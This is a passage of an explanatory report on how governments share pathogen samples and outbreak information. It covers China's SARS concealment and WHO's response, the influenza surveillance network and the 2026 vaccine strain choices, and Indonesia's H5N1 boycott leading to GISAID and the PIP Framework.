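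On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that the outbreak was under effective control and that Beijing had reported only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, the retired chief of surgery at a military hospital in Beijing, contradicted him in a letter to an Asian news magazine. He wrote that the city's military hospitals had significantly more cases and that hospital officials had orders not to tell the public about SARS. Peterson dates Jiang's public accusation to 9 April. *Time* magazine reported that officials had moved patients between hospitals during WHO visits to hide the scale of the outbreak.

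On 15 April a WHO team got permission to visit the military hospitals, but not to report what it found there. The next day it estimated that Beijing might have as many as 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. On 20 April the authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases. Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, lost their jobs.

Deliberate concealment and poor reporting probably both contributed to China's low count of SARS cases. A Chinese vice-minister said the ministry had been unable to collect figures for patients scattered across 70 hospitals, and a doctor's report of a suspected case could take up to seven days to reach the local health authorities. But poor reporting does not explain the orders to keep quiet, or why the official figures left out patients in military hospitals.

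According to GAO, pressure from WHO, the US government and the international media helped persuade China to be more open. Chinese leaders cited the rising number of cases and the effects on travel and trade as reasons. WHO could not have produced this change alone, because it needed Jiang to say where the missing patients were and journalists to publish what he said.

### Finding the virus

On 17 March, WHO asked 11 laboratories in nine countries to work together to find the cause of SARS, according to *SARS and Population Health Technology*. The network later grew to 13 laboratories. WHO modelled it on its influenza network and used some of the same laboratories.

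The scientists held daily teleconferences and posted results on a secure WHO website shared by all the laboratories. They exchanged genetic sequences, electron-microscope pictures, tissue from people who had died and test results from patients' samples. This made it easier to rule out false leads, such as a German group's early evidence that pointed to a paramyxovirus. Between 21 and 24 March, three of the laboratories independently isolated a new coronavirus, and in mid-April the network announced that it was the cause of SARS. A Canadian centre had already put its genome online on 13 April. WHO then gave laboratories chosen by health ministries free materials for checking the accuracy of diagnostic tests.

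WHO's published account of the network contains no formal rules about credit. WHO wrote that the participants put aside their usual competition for publication and prestige, though it had an interest in presenting its own project that way. The participants did publish one paper in *The Lancet* under the network's name. Such goodwill was easier to maintain for a month in an emergency than it would be over years, when patents and careers are at stake.

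Mainland China did not join WHO's laboratory network until 28 March, although its military scientists had identified a coronavirus as a possible cause by early March. One of them told GAO that they were instructed to defer to the government's disease control centre, which still blamed *Chlamydia*. They were not allowed to tell WHO directly. If they had joined the network at the start, they could have pointed the other laboratories to the right family of viruses.

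### Acting without clear authority

During the outbreak, WHO acted on news reports and emails, advised travellers to avoid parts of member states and publicly contradicted a government's figures. The International Health Regulations then in force gave it no clear authority for any of this. In May 2003, before the outbreak had ended, WHO wrote that cases in Guangdong "were not openly reported" and that this had made international spread almost inevitable. It said that a government that conceals an outbreak loses credibility abroad and damages its own economy.

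These actions worked partly because none of them needed China's consent. By March, WHO also had data on patients in Vietnam, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada, so China could no longer keep the disease secret by refusing access to Guangdong. WHO would have had much less evidence if SARS had stayed inside China. The travel advice also made silence less useful for protecting business. Airline traffic in the region fell by 40% to 50% in April and May, although fear of the disease would have kept many people at home even without WHO's advice.

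Some of the strongest objections came from Canada, which had reported Toronto's cases to WHO on 14 March. WHO extended its travel advice to Toronto on 23 April, and Canada's health ministry formally protested the next day, arguing that the advice relied on outdated information. Some people, including the city's deputy mayor, suggested that WHO had added a place outside Asia to appease China. WHO lifted the advice on 30 April. Officials from Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan complained to GAO that the evidence was weak, that WHO had not explained its decisions and that they had had no time to prepare.

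Their complaints revealed a problem with using travel advice as pressure. WHO can only warn people about cases it knows of, so a government that reports its cases honestly may suffer before one that hides them. But WHO does not appear to have suffered lasting political damage. In May 2003 its members passed two resolutions, which Heymann and Rodier describe as endorsing how it had gathered information and supported the response.

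### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan was not a WHO member, so it had no regular channel to the organization. A senior Taiwanese official told GAO that Taiwan had received no official communication from China about the outbreak in Guangdong, despite close business and travel links. When Taiwan found its first imported case, it asked WHO for help, and WHO passed the request to the U.S. CDC. A CDC team arrived in mid-March, and 30 CDC experts worked in Taiwan between March and July.

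WHO did not send its own staff to Taiwan until 3 May, when Taiwan already had 100 probable cases. By 18 May, Taiwan had 344 cases and 40 deaths. A Taiwanese account published by the policy institute Pacific Forum (2004) complained that Taiwan could not get information from WHO during the first weeks. *An American Response to China's SARS Failures*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, claimed that China had prevented Taiwan from reporting cases to WHO and had barred WHO from contacting Taiwan.

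It is hard to say how much harm Taiwan's exclusion did. Taiwan could read WHO's public alerts, and it initially isolated its imported cases successfully. The larger outbreak began when its hospitals failed to recognise locally acquired cases, which Taiwanese officials blamed on a lack of expertise in infection control. WHO also found that senior politicians had sometimes ignored technical advice. Still, WHO staff with experience from Hanoi and Hong Kong might have helped with those hospital problems if they had come in March. Taiwan got help because a friendly member was willing to act as go-between, and another excluded government might not have had one.

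### What the 2005 revision took from SARS

SARS made the long-running revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR) urgent. A May 2003 resolution, which was not legally binding, asked the Director-General to consider unofficial sources and, when necessary, to send teams to investigate outbreaks on site. The 2005 IHR then turned much of what WHO had improvised into law, including its use of unofficial reports and its advice on travel. The United States had wanted both a list of diseases that governments must always report and general criteria for reporting, and Annex 2 of the 2005 IHR contains both.

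China had started to change before then. New domestic regulations required officials to report public health emergencies within two hours. When a man in Guangdong went to hospital with SARS-like symptoms on 20 December 2003, China told WHO six days later and sent samples to laboratories in Hong Kong. It was slower with a doctor who fell ill on 7 January 2004, whose case it reported to WHO only on 30 January.

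WHO's members did not accept inspections without consent. A draft from January 2004 had dropped the old requirement that WHO get a government's permission before inspecting, and a senior WHO official told GAO that the wording was deliberately vague so that members could debate it. Had the 2005 rules been in force during SARS, China would have had to report the outbreak in Guangdong, but it could still have kept WHO's experts waiting in Beijing for more than five weeks.

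## How do influenza viruses move between rival countries?

Influenza viruses reach foreign laboratories mainly through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), the laboratory network that WHO coordinates. National laboratories test patients' samples and send some of the viruses to a few larger centres, including ones in the United States, China and Russia. Experts from these centres compare the viruses twice a year, and WHO then recommends which ones manufacturers should use in vaccines.

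In February 2026 WHO's influenza network had 165 institutions in 138 countries, areas or territories, according to WHO's *Post-presser links* (2026). Five African countries gained national centres in 2025. The network has survived the Cold War, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the US withdrawal from WHO, but it has been less reliable when a virus was new and dangerous.

### From a swab in Sri Lanka to a vaccine

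On 30 December 2025 someone in Sri Lanka took a sample from a patient with influenza. Two months later the virus, now called A/Sri Lanka/111/2025, appeared in WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026). The name consists of the influenza type, the place, a serial number and the year.

Samples like this one normally go from a clinic to a National Influenza Centre, the laboratory that represents a country in the network. The centre identifies the type of influenza and reports its counts to FluNet, WHO's public database. National centres in 135 WHO member states report to FluNet, according to CDC training slides.

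The national centre then sends a small selection of its viruses to a WHO Collaborating Centre, one of the larger laboratories that study viruses from many countries. GISRS laboratories collect and test 10 to 12 million samples a year, but for the February 2026 report, laboratories checked only 6,168 viruses for resistance to the main class of influenza drugs.

The collaborating centre grows the virus and sequences its genes. The Sri Lankan virus belonged to subclade K, a new branch of the H3N2 subtype. To check whether existing vaccines would protect against such a virus, scientists infect ferrets with a known strain, take serum from their blood and measure how far they can dilute it before its antibodies stop blocking the new virus.

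The vaccines then in use in the northern hemisphere were based on older H3N2 viruses, one of them from Croatia. Serum from ferrets infected with the Croatian virus blocked that virus up to a dilution of 320, but the Sri Lankan virus only up to 40. Serum from ferrets infected with a subclade K virus from Darwin, Australia, blocked the Sri Lankan virus up to a dilution of 1,280. A vaccine based on the Darwin virus would therefore probably match the Sri Lankan virus better.

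Ferrets are a stand-in for people, so laboratories also tested serum from vaccinated children, adults and older adults. This serum was also often significantly weaker against recent H3N2 viruses than against the vaccine strain. The scientists also had forecasts of which variants would spread and confidential estimates of how well current vaccines were working.

About 50 scientists reviewed the evidence in Istanbul, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). On 27 February, after four days of discussion, WHO recommended Darwin viruses for the H3N2 part of the next northern vaccine. It named one virus for vaccines made in eggs and another for vaccines made in other ways, because a virus can change as it adapts to eggs. In one group of influenza B viruses that was becoming more common, every available egg-grown sample had lost a feature that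 affected how well antibodies recognised the virus. Scientists would not have found this from the genetic sequences of the original viruses alone.

Specialist laboratories also prepare candidate vaccine viruses, which are versions suitable for mass production. WHO told manufacturers and regulators which strains it had chosen on the morning of the announcement, but national authorities decide which vaccines to approve. In the United States, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 7–0 in March for the strains WHO had recommended for vaccines not made in eggs (ContagionLive, 2026). The vaccine company CSL Seqirus later said it had finished making its vaccine for the season and shipped most orders. It also mentioned reports of supply problems elsewhere in the market after WHO changed all three strains.

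Sharing viruses quickly did not give people a matching vaccine that winter. Subclade K emerged in July and August 2025, months after the February meeting that chose the strains for the 2025–26 northern season. By the time laboratories showed the mismatch, manufacturers had too little time left to replace the vaccine before the season ended.

### What each participant gives and gets

| Participant | Gives | Gets |
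|---|---|---|
| Clinics and hospitals | Patients' samples | Information on which viruses are spreading |
| National Influenza Centres | Test results and selected viruses | Detailed analysis of their viruses, and access to reference strains |
| Collaborating Centres | Staff, laboratory work and reference strains | Viruses from many countries and a role in choosing strains |
| Regulators' laboratories | Candidate vaccine viruses and testing materials | Early knowledge of the strains they will have to assess |
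| Manufacturers | Vaccines, and some research funding | Strains to work with and a shared starting date |
| WHO | Coordination and money for shipping | A continuous picture of influenza worldwide |

WHO counts nine collaborating centres, and its February report lists advisers from seven. Two of the seven are in the United States, at the CDC in Atlanta and in Memphis, and the others are in Beijing, Koltsovo in Siberia, London, Melbourne and Tokyo.

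Laboratories can request reference viruses from the centres in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne or Tokyo. WHO lists four suppliers of the candidate vaccine viruses and testing materials that manufacturers use to make vaccine, and they are in Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States. China and Russia help choose the vaccine strains, but neither has a supplier on that list.

Manufacturers also pay for some of the research. CSL Seqirus has funded work at the Atlanta and Melbourne centres, and the drug industry's international federation has funded work in London and Melbourne. WHO reviewed these interests and decided they did not conflict with the meeting's work. The money helps keep laboratories running, but a country that cannot afford vaccines may see it as a sign that the network serves the companies.

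### Rivals in the same network

The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System has a more mixed history than WHO suggests when it says on its page about the network that it has fostered "global confidence and trust" for over half a century.

WHO founded the network in 1952, when the two largest communist states were outside the organisation. The Soviet Union had stopped taking part in 1949, and the government in Beijing did not take China's seat until 1972. In 1957, a new influenza virus, H2N2, began spreading in southern China. Chinese laboratories had no regular channel to the network, so foreign scientists began working on the virus only after it had caused a large outbreak in Hong Kong in April. The resulting pandemic killed around a million people. Vaccine makers might have gained several weeks if China had been in the network. But membership might not have been enough, since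 China was a member in 2002 and still concealed SARS.

The Soviet Union returned to WHO in the late 1950s, and its laboratories later took part in the network. In late 1977 it reported outbreaks of H1N1, a subtype that had not circulated for about 20 years. People abroad called the disease "Russian flu", although scientists later learned that it had appeared in northern China months earlier. The virus was so similar to strains from around 1950 that many scientists suspected it had come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Viruses still reached laboratories abroad in time for manufacturers to add H1N1 to vaccines in 1978.

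Russia still takes part. Its adviser for the February 2026 meeting, Vasily Marchenko, came from the centre in Koltsovo, home to an institute that worked on viral weapons in the Soviet period. WHO lists him alongside scientists from Atlanta, London and Beijing, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The list shows that governments were willing to let their experts work together, but not how many of its viruses Russia shares or how quickly.

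The evidence for China is better, at least for warnings. Between late September 2025 and February 2026, governments reported 25 human infections with influenza viruses from animals. China reported 17, including 14 of H9N2, a bird influenza virus. At the February meeting, WHO recommended developing a new candidate vaccine virus against H9N2. These reports may not cover every case in China, but they show that the government still passes on news that could make its poultry trade look dangerous.

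China has a less consistent record on samples. The CDC soon received live H7N9 viruses from China in 2013, but by 2018 American researchers were complaining that China was withholding samples, a claim the CDC partly disputed. Both countries used the same network each time, so membership alone cannot explain the change.

Worsening relations are one possible explanation, since the dispute became public during the trade war between the two countries. Another is that China had less to gain from sharing. In 2013, H7N9 had never been seen in people before, and foreign laboratories could help assess the danger. By 2018, China's own scientists knew the virus well, and samples had become valuable for research and vaccines. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much either reason mattered. Either way, the network could not make China send the samples.

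### The United States leaves WHO

The network's most recent test was the withdrawal from WHO of the United States, which had helped to run the network. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the government declared it complete a year later. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its member states.

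The United States had traditionally provided around 18% of WHO's funding, more than any other country (RNZ, 2026). By the time it left, it had stopped all payments and recalled its staff. Estimates of its unpaid dues include $278 million and about $260 million (Bloomberg Government, *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million*, 2026). The Associated Press, citing a WHO official, reported only that the US owed more than $130 million (Firstpost, 2026). A State Department spokesperson ruled out any payment before the withdrawal date (*US officially out of WHO, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars unpaid*).

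Losing this money directly affected virus sharing, because WHO pays to ship samples to the collaborating centres. Wenqing Zhang, who heads WHO's work on respiratory threats, said in February 2026 that the sudden funding gap had caused a drop in shipments in 2025. She said laboratories and collaborating centres had then made up for it, and the number of viruses shared had increased. Many rich countries paid for their own shipments, which let WHO spend its money on samples from poorer ones.

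WHO gave no figures for the fall or the recovery, and it had an interest in reassuring people that its recommendations were sound. Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's centre for emerging infectious diseases until 2025, told NPR that the recent increase "does not mean things are back to normal". A donor may cover a courier's bill for one season, but persuading donors to do so every year is harder.

The US government said it would work directly with other countries instead. A senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told ABC News (2026) that the department already had more than 2,000 staff in 63 countries and agreements with "hundreds of countries", though there are only about 200 countries in the world. Sixty-three is fewer than half the number of countries with laboratories in GISRS. Bilateral agreements might be enough to get viruses from friendly governments, but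 the United States would also need them from governments with which it has poor relations.

When the United States left the WHO, HHS said that it had ended participation in WHO-sponsored working groups. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reported that HHS would deal with the WHO only in a limited capacity to complete the withdrawal. HealthDay's *Trump Officially Cuts Ties With WHO, Ending Decadeslong Partnership* (2026) reported that officials were still discussing whether CDC experts could go to the February strain meeting.

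Within weeks the US government decided to let US participants take part by video. HHS told NPR that they would only provide technical expertise, share surveillance data and contribute to the scientific discussions behind the strain recommendations. It said their participation did not change the US position on leaving WHO.

These limits still allowed the CDC to do most of what it had done before. WHO's report lists Rebecca Kondor of the Atlanta centre as an adviser, like the experts from Beijing and Koltsovo. The other American adviser, Richard Webby, represented the Memphis centre, which is not a government laboratory. He helped WHO present the results to the press, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant*.

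Jernigan feared that the United States would lose influence over the choice of strains. CDC scientists have had a lot of sway in these meetings, and he thought that other countries might be less inclined to follow their advice if the Americans attended only by video. The United States did not lose that influence in February. The new vaccine covers subclade K, which had caused many infections in the United States, and WHO chose viruses from Missouri and Pennsylvania for its other components. But one meeting cannot rule out a slow loss of influence.

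At the next meeting, which began on 21 September 2026, WHO kept the same strains for the southern hemisphere's 2027 season, including the viruses from Missouri and Pennsylvania, according to Dall's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. WHO (2026) had invited representatives of the collaborating centres, which include the CDC, but neither its notice nor Dall's article reports whether CDC scientists attended. Their absence would have been a clearer sign of decline than anything that happened in February.

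American regulators still rely on GISRS, although the US government no longer helps to fund it. On 1 October the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended H1N1, H3N2 and influenza B strains for the southern vaccine, according to *Les experts consultatifs de la FDA américaine recommandent les souches du vaccin* (S K and Mahatole). One adviser, the epidemiologist Arnold Monto, said the decision had been very easy because little had changed since the northern selection. To support using the same H1N1 strain in the 2026–27 northern vaccine as in the 2026 southern one, the FDA (2026) had cited data in March that GISRS had collected and reviewed.

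### Mutual benefit or a special case?

Rivals may stay in the network because they regularly benefit from it. Influenza changes constantly, so no country can collect enough viruses once and then leave. Each season's vaccine depends on samples from places where the virus is currently spreading, including countries a government may dislike. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, told NPR that the administration would eventually find that there was no other way to protect the country.

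The American case supports this reading better than the Russian or Chinese one, because the US government had publicly rejected WHO and still sent its scientists to the meeting. It could have waited for the published recommendations, which anyone can read. WHO (2026) also planned a free information session in Lyon on 25 September for regulators, manufacturers and other interested institutions. By taking part in the meeting, the CDC saw the data behind the recommendations and could argue for strains that suited American patients.

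Another reading is that seasonal influenza samples are unusually easy to share. Almost every country has the disease, so sending a sample does not mark the sender as the source of an outbreak. The strain meetings take place on fixed dates, laboratories have used similar tests for decades, and manufacturers need to know the chosen strains in time for production. Companies plan to make up to 135 million doses for the American market alone in 2026–27. Few other diseases offer governments such a large and predictable reward for cooperating.

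H7N9 is useful for choosing between these readings because it was influenza but had few of these advantages. It was new to people, and foreign governments associated it with China. China still sent its warning and the genetic sequences quickly in 2013, when it had much to gain from outside help. Its later reluctance to share samples fits the first reading, since countries share less once they benefit less. It also fits the second, because routine exchange of seasonal viruses did not create an obligation that carried over to a more valuable virus.

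The evidence suggests that rival countries keep their experts in the influenza network because of the benefits of its routine work. Those benefits depend on features of seasonal influenza that a dangerous new virus may not have. The routine work can still help in an emergency, because laboratories already know whom to contact and how to ship a virus. WHO drew on such contacts for its SARS network in 2003.

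Even for influenza, the benefits of sharing viruses are unequal. Rich countries get strains that match their own epidemics and have companies that can turn them into vaccine. A poorer country may send viruses for years and then be unable to buy the vaccine that manufacturers make from them, which was Indonesia's complaint when it stopped sharing H5N1 samples.

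## Why did Indonesia stop sharing H5N1 viruses, and what came of it?

Indonesia stopped sending samples of the bird flu virus H5N1 abroad in December 2006, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines it did not expect to be able to afford. After years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011. Companies that receive potentially pandemic influenza viruses through the framework promise to provide WHO with vaccines, medicines or other benefits in return. Governments are now negotiating a similar exchange for other diseases and hope to finish by May 2027.

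### From free samples to a boycott

Indonesia identified its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005. About a year later, its health ministry had confirmed 56 infections and 44 deaths, the most deaths of any country, according to a Wilson Center introduction by Muchhala. Cases reached 69 by late September 2006 (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia reports 69th H5N1 case*, 2006) and 116 by the end of 2007.

About a quarter of those 116 patients belonged to ten clusters of blood relatives. Relatives often share a house and its chickens, so a cluster does not prove that people are infecting each other. But a virus that had begun to spread between people would probably show up first in such clusters, and scientists need samples to look for the mutations that would allow such spread.

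Until the end of 2006, Indonesia sent patients' specimens to two laboratories in WHO's influenza network, at the US CDC and Hong Kong University. The Indonesian officials Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and Soendoro, with the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, explained the change of policy in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). CIDRAP News summarised their case in *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008).

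Their complaints began in April 2006, when foreign scientists presented results from Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Other scientists offered Indonesians co-authorship of a paper only when the manuscript was nearly finished. The officials pointed to WHO guidance from March 2005, under which its reference laboratories would seek the supplying country's permission before publishing and would not pass viruses outside their network without it.

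WHO declined to comment specifically on the article, so the evidence for these incidents comes mainly from Indonesia. Another grievance has better support, because WHO acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified H5N1 viruses from its network without the supplying countries' consent (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*).

In May 2006, H5N1 infected a family in Karo, Sumatra. Seven of the eight confirmed and probable patients died, and some people feared a pandemic was starting. Critics faulted Indonesia for giving the genetic data only to a small circle of researchers linked to WHO and the CDC. Indonesia then agreed to put its sequences in GenBank, a public database, but stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases. It still sent viruses to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine development.

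Late in 2006 a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to develop a vaccine from an Indonesian H5N1 virus, which Indonesia had not agreed to. Fidler describes the vaccine as already in development, so it is unclear how far the company had got. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett date the halt in sample sharing to 20 December 2006, while the Indonesian officials date their decision to January 2007.

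The dispute continued despite deals, statements and promised funding in early 2007. Reuters reported on 7 February that Indonesia had signed a bird influenza vaccine pact with the drug company Baxter, and a joint statement with WHO followed on 16 February. In March, the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, develop vaccine production and a stockpile. A declaration from Jakarta that month covered responsible ways to share bird influenza viruses and the resulting benefits.

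Indonesia agreed in May to resume sharing, but by August it had sent WHO only three specimens. The specimens that a laboratory in Japan received in May contained virus fragments but no live virus, so WHO considered them unusable, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007). In September, Indonesia shared samples from two people who had died in Bali. It sent more the following February, reportedly after the president reacted to Supari's accusations that the United States was misusing the viruses, according to Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists*.

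The dispute then began to affect warnings as well. On 5 June 2008 Supari said that the government would no longer report human cases and deaths promptly. By 13 June it had still not publicly confirmed that a woman had died of H5N1 on 3 June, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesian government mum as AP reports H5N1 case* (2008). A WHO official said that Indonesia had promised to keep the organisation informed, as the IHR required, so it may have told WHO about cases that it kept from the public. But having bargained over samples, the government was now also talking about delaying news of cases, which it had a clear legal duty to report to WHO.

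### The argument over viral sovereignty

Viral sovereignty is the idea that a country has sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory and may decide who gets access to them. Indonesia based its claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises countries' control over their genetic resources and requires others to obtain consent and agree terms before using them. The treaty's supporters wanted to stop foreign companies from profiting from a poor country's plants and animals while giving its people nothing.

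Supari also argued that the system was unfair. Indonesia supplied viruses for free, companies made vaccines from them, and rich countries bought the vaccines. She told *TIME* magazine in 2007 that unequal access to vaccines was "more dangerous than a pandemic", according to NYSEAN's *Indonesia Has Vaccine Capacity but Needs More Support*. According to the Indonesian officials themselves, most developing countries supported Indonesia's position.

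Some prominent critics thought Indonesia's claim to sovereignty over its viruses put everyone in danger. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett attacked it in the *Washington Post* in August 2008 under the headline "'Sovereignty' That Risks Global Health". Garrett and Fidler had already set out the medical case in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007). They reported that H5N1 had spread from 17 countries at the end of 2005 to 60 by September 2007, and that most human cases since January 2006 had been in Indonesia. They argued that scientists had to examine each new virus for mutations, so missing samples from Indonesia were particularly dangerous.

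But Garrett and Fidler conceded much of Indonesia's complaint about vaccines. Manufacturers typically made 250 to 300 million doses of influenza vaccine a year, and most recipients lived in rich countries. Garrett and Fidler proposed a stockpile in Hong Kong of more than 500 million doses, updated every year and paid for by rich countries and the larger Asian economies. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, would run it and press Indonesia to share its viruses. They admitted the purchases might make vaccine scarcer and more expensive for poor countries outside the region.

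Fidler's legal analysis suggests that Indonesia had a better case than its critics' tone implies. When the dispute began, no treaty required countries to share influenza samples, and the old IHR did not cover influenza. Sharing was not clearly required by custom either, because a practice becomes binding under international law only if countries follow it out of a sense of legal obligation, and it was unclear that they had shared viruses for that reason.

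He thought Indonesia's argument from the biodiversity treaty was much weaker. The treaty aims to conserve living things that a country has protected and cultivated, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, and the government wanted to eradicate it. The treaty's members treated bird influenza as a threat to wildlife. This is a strong objection to the analogy, but it does not by itself give any other country a right to the virus, and the Assembly's resolution of May 2007 recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources.

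The revised IHR took effect on 15 June 2007, and governments disagreed about whether the rules required them to share samples. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, argued that countries that withheld viruses would fail the IHR. The United States said countries had to share both data and samples "without preconditions". Supporters of this view appeal to the purpose of the rules, arguing that information about a new influenza virus is of limited use if nobody can examine the virus.

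Indonesia relied on the wording of Article 6, which requires governments to give WHO "public health information" and does not list samples. In January 2004, negotiators considered a duty to provide samples after a suspected deliberate release, but the final text left it out. Fidler sets out the arguments for and against reading Article 6 to cover samples, and concludes that they may matter less than who has the virus. He also thought neither side wanted a definitive ruling, because one of them would have lost.

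Indonesia's reading seems to fit the wording better. The negotiators knew that countries had withheld samples before, and they could have written in a duty to share them. But even if Indonesia had a right to withhold its samples, that alone did not make it wise to do so, because its refusal could have done great harm.

No H5N1 pandemic began during the dispute, so nobody can say how much harm withholding the viruses would have done in one. Not all influenza scientists condemned Indonesia. In the interview *One world, one health*, Peter Horby said the country's objection had a positive effect because it made people think about sharing the benefits of research fairly.

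### GISAID and the ownership of sequences

Indonesia's complaints about credit and permission also applied to genetic sequences, which can be shared without shipping virus samples. In the early 2000s, influenza scientists used a database, partly funded by the CDC, at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. When H5N1 began to spread internationally in 2004, several affected countries did not want WHO to release their data without permission, so the database's managers put the H5 sequences in a password-protected section for people working on H5 viruses.

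This reassured some governments but annoyed scientists who were left out. In February 2006 Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary scientist, received a virus from infected birds in Nigeria, the first such sample from Africa. The managers offered her access to the closed section if she shared her findings there. She refused and put the sequence in GenBank, where anyone can read data anonymously.

Peter Bogner, a studio executive who had licensed media content and had no background in influenza, helped to broker a compromise. He had political contacts in Indonesia and persuaded Supari to release the Karo sequences. In August 2006 he, Capua and two American scientists published a letter in *Nature*, with more than 70 signatories, calling for a consortium to share bird influenza data. The letter proposed moving the data to open databases within six months, but Bogner and several influenza scientists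 doubted that databases with anonymous access could settle the arguments about fairness.

The result was GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data. It launched at the World Health Assembly in May 2008. Anyone can use it, scientist or not, after proving who they are once and accepting its terms. Users must:

- credit the people who supplied the data, and make best efforts to work with them on any analysis;
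- share their own data with other users;
- not pass data on to anyone who has not registered;
- not restrict how others may use the data.

GISAID's terms let companies develop vaccines and drugs from the sequences, while the contributor keeps any rights in the data. Those rights would be hard to protect in an open archive, but GISAID can identify its users, which gives a government or laboratory some control over a sequence after sharing it. That control is limited in practice, because "best efforts" is a vague standard and a scientist in Jakarta might struggle to prove that a distant laboratory had not met it.

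Laboratory staff from the CDC, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing helped design the GISAID database. Bogner paid most of the start-up costs, and Germany became the official host after a contract dispute with the first operators in Switzerland. Shu and McCauley (2017), in *GISAID*, praised the database as a trusted way to share even unpublished data. Both had a stake in it, since Shu worked at China's influenza centre and McCauley co-chaired GISAID's scientific council. But China's use of GISAID for the H7N9 sequences in 2013 is good evidence that China found the terms acceptable.

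In May 2008, Indonesia promised to start sharing H5N1 sequences immediately with GISAID, a new public database. Experts welcomed this but worried that live viruses would be more useful, according to CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008). GISAID met Indonesia's demands for credit and control over its data, but it could not supply vaccine, which was the larger part of the dispute.

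### What companies promise under the PIP Framework

WHO's members took until May 2011 to agree on vaccines, when they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not the seasonal viruses that WHO's network handles routinely. The Framework itself is a non-binding resolution, so its legal force comes from two standard contracts.

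One contract, WHO's *SMTA 1*, covers transfers between the laboratories WHO has designated for influenza work. The other, WHO's *SMTA 2*, is between WHO and any company, university or other outside body that receives a virus. The recipient may pass the virus only to others who have signed with WHO. A public online system tracks the shipments, which addresses Indonesia's complaint that its viruses had gone to companies without its knowledge.

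In the 2011 version of the outside contract, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these six commitments:

1. donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced;
2. reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
3. donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs;
4. reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
5. license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
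6. license it royalty-free to those manufacturers or to WHO.

The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%. A company could choose both licensing options and promise no doses, which might still help a country that has a factory but would do little for a country without one. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic kits, have to choose only one commitment, from a different list. Universities only have to consider contributing. Of the 76 universities that had signed by the time of WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, 29 had offered something anyway, usually training.

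That page also lists contracts with 15 vaccine and antiviral manufacturers and two large makers of diagnostics. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts in total and says that they secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, as well as up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Manufacturers that use WHO's influenza network also pay for preparedness. Together they are meant to contribute $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Each company's share depends on its sales of seasonal vaccine. WHO had collected $350 million by 2026 and used the money to support 86 countries in areas such as laboratories, drug regulation and pandemic planning. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* notes that most manufacturers pay although they are not obliged to, and that some in industry feel WHO ignores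 their views on how to spend the money.

### The promises no pandemic has tested

No influenza pandemic has begun since WHO's members adopted the PIP Framework, so no company has had to deliver vaccine under it. COVID-19 did not trigger the contracts, because a coronavirus caused it. WHO distributed vaccines and antivirals to poorer countries during the 2009 influenza pandemic, two years before the Framework existed.

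WHO's 11% may also sound more generous than it is. If factories made one billion doses in the first months of a pandemic and every company kept its promise, WHO would get about 110 million doses, enough for 55 million people if each needed two. Companies would sell some of those doses at affordable prices rather than donate them. WHO says its contracts secure about four times the pandemic vaccine available in 2009, presumably meaning the amount available to WHO.

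A government might also block vaccine exports from a factory on its territory while its own people were unprotected. The model contract provides for binding arbitration, but only on conditions both sides agree to, and it leaves liability and governing law to each negotiation. Even a ruling in WHO's favour could come after the doses had gone elsewhere. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has as much bargaining power with companies as the Framework's negotiators expected.

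Another gap is that the PIP Framework discusses genetic sequences but does not count them as biological materials, so they are not shared under the same contracts as viruses, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. A company that makes a vaccine from a published sequence, as Novartis did for H7N9, might never have to sign the contract. It might still sign because it wants live viruses for testing or already has an agreement with WHO, but access to the virus gives WHO less leverage than it did in 2011.

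### A bargain for every pandemic disease

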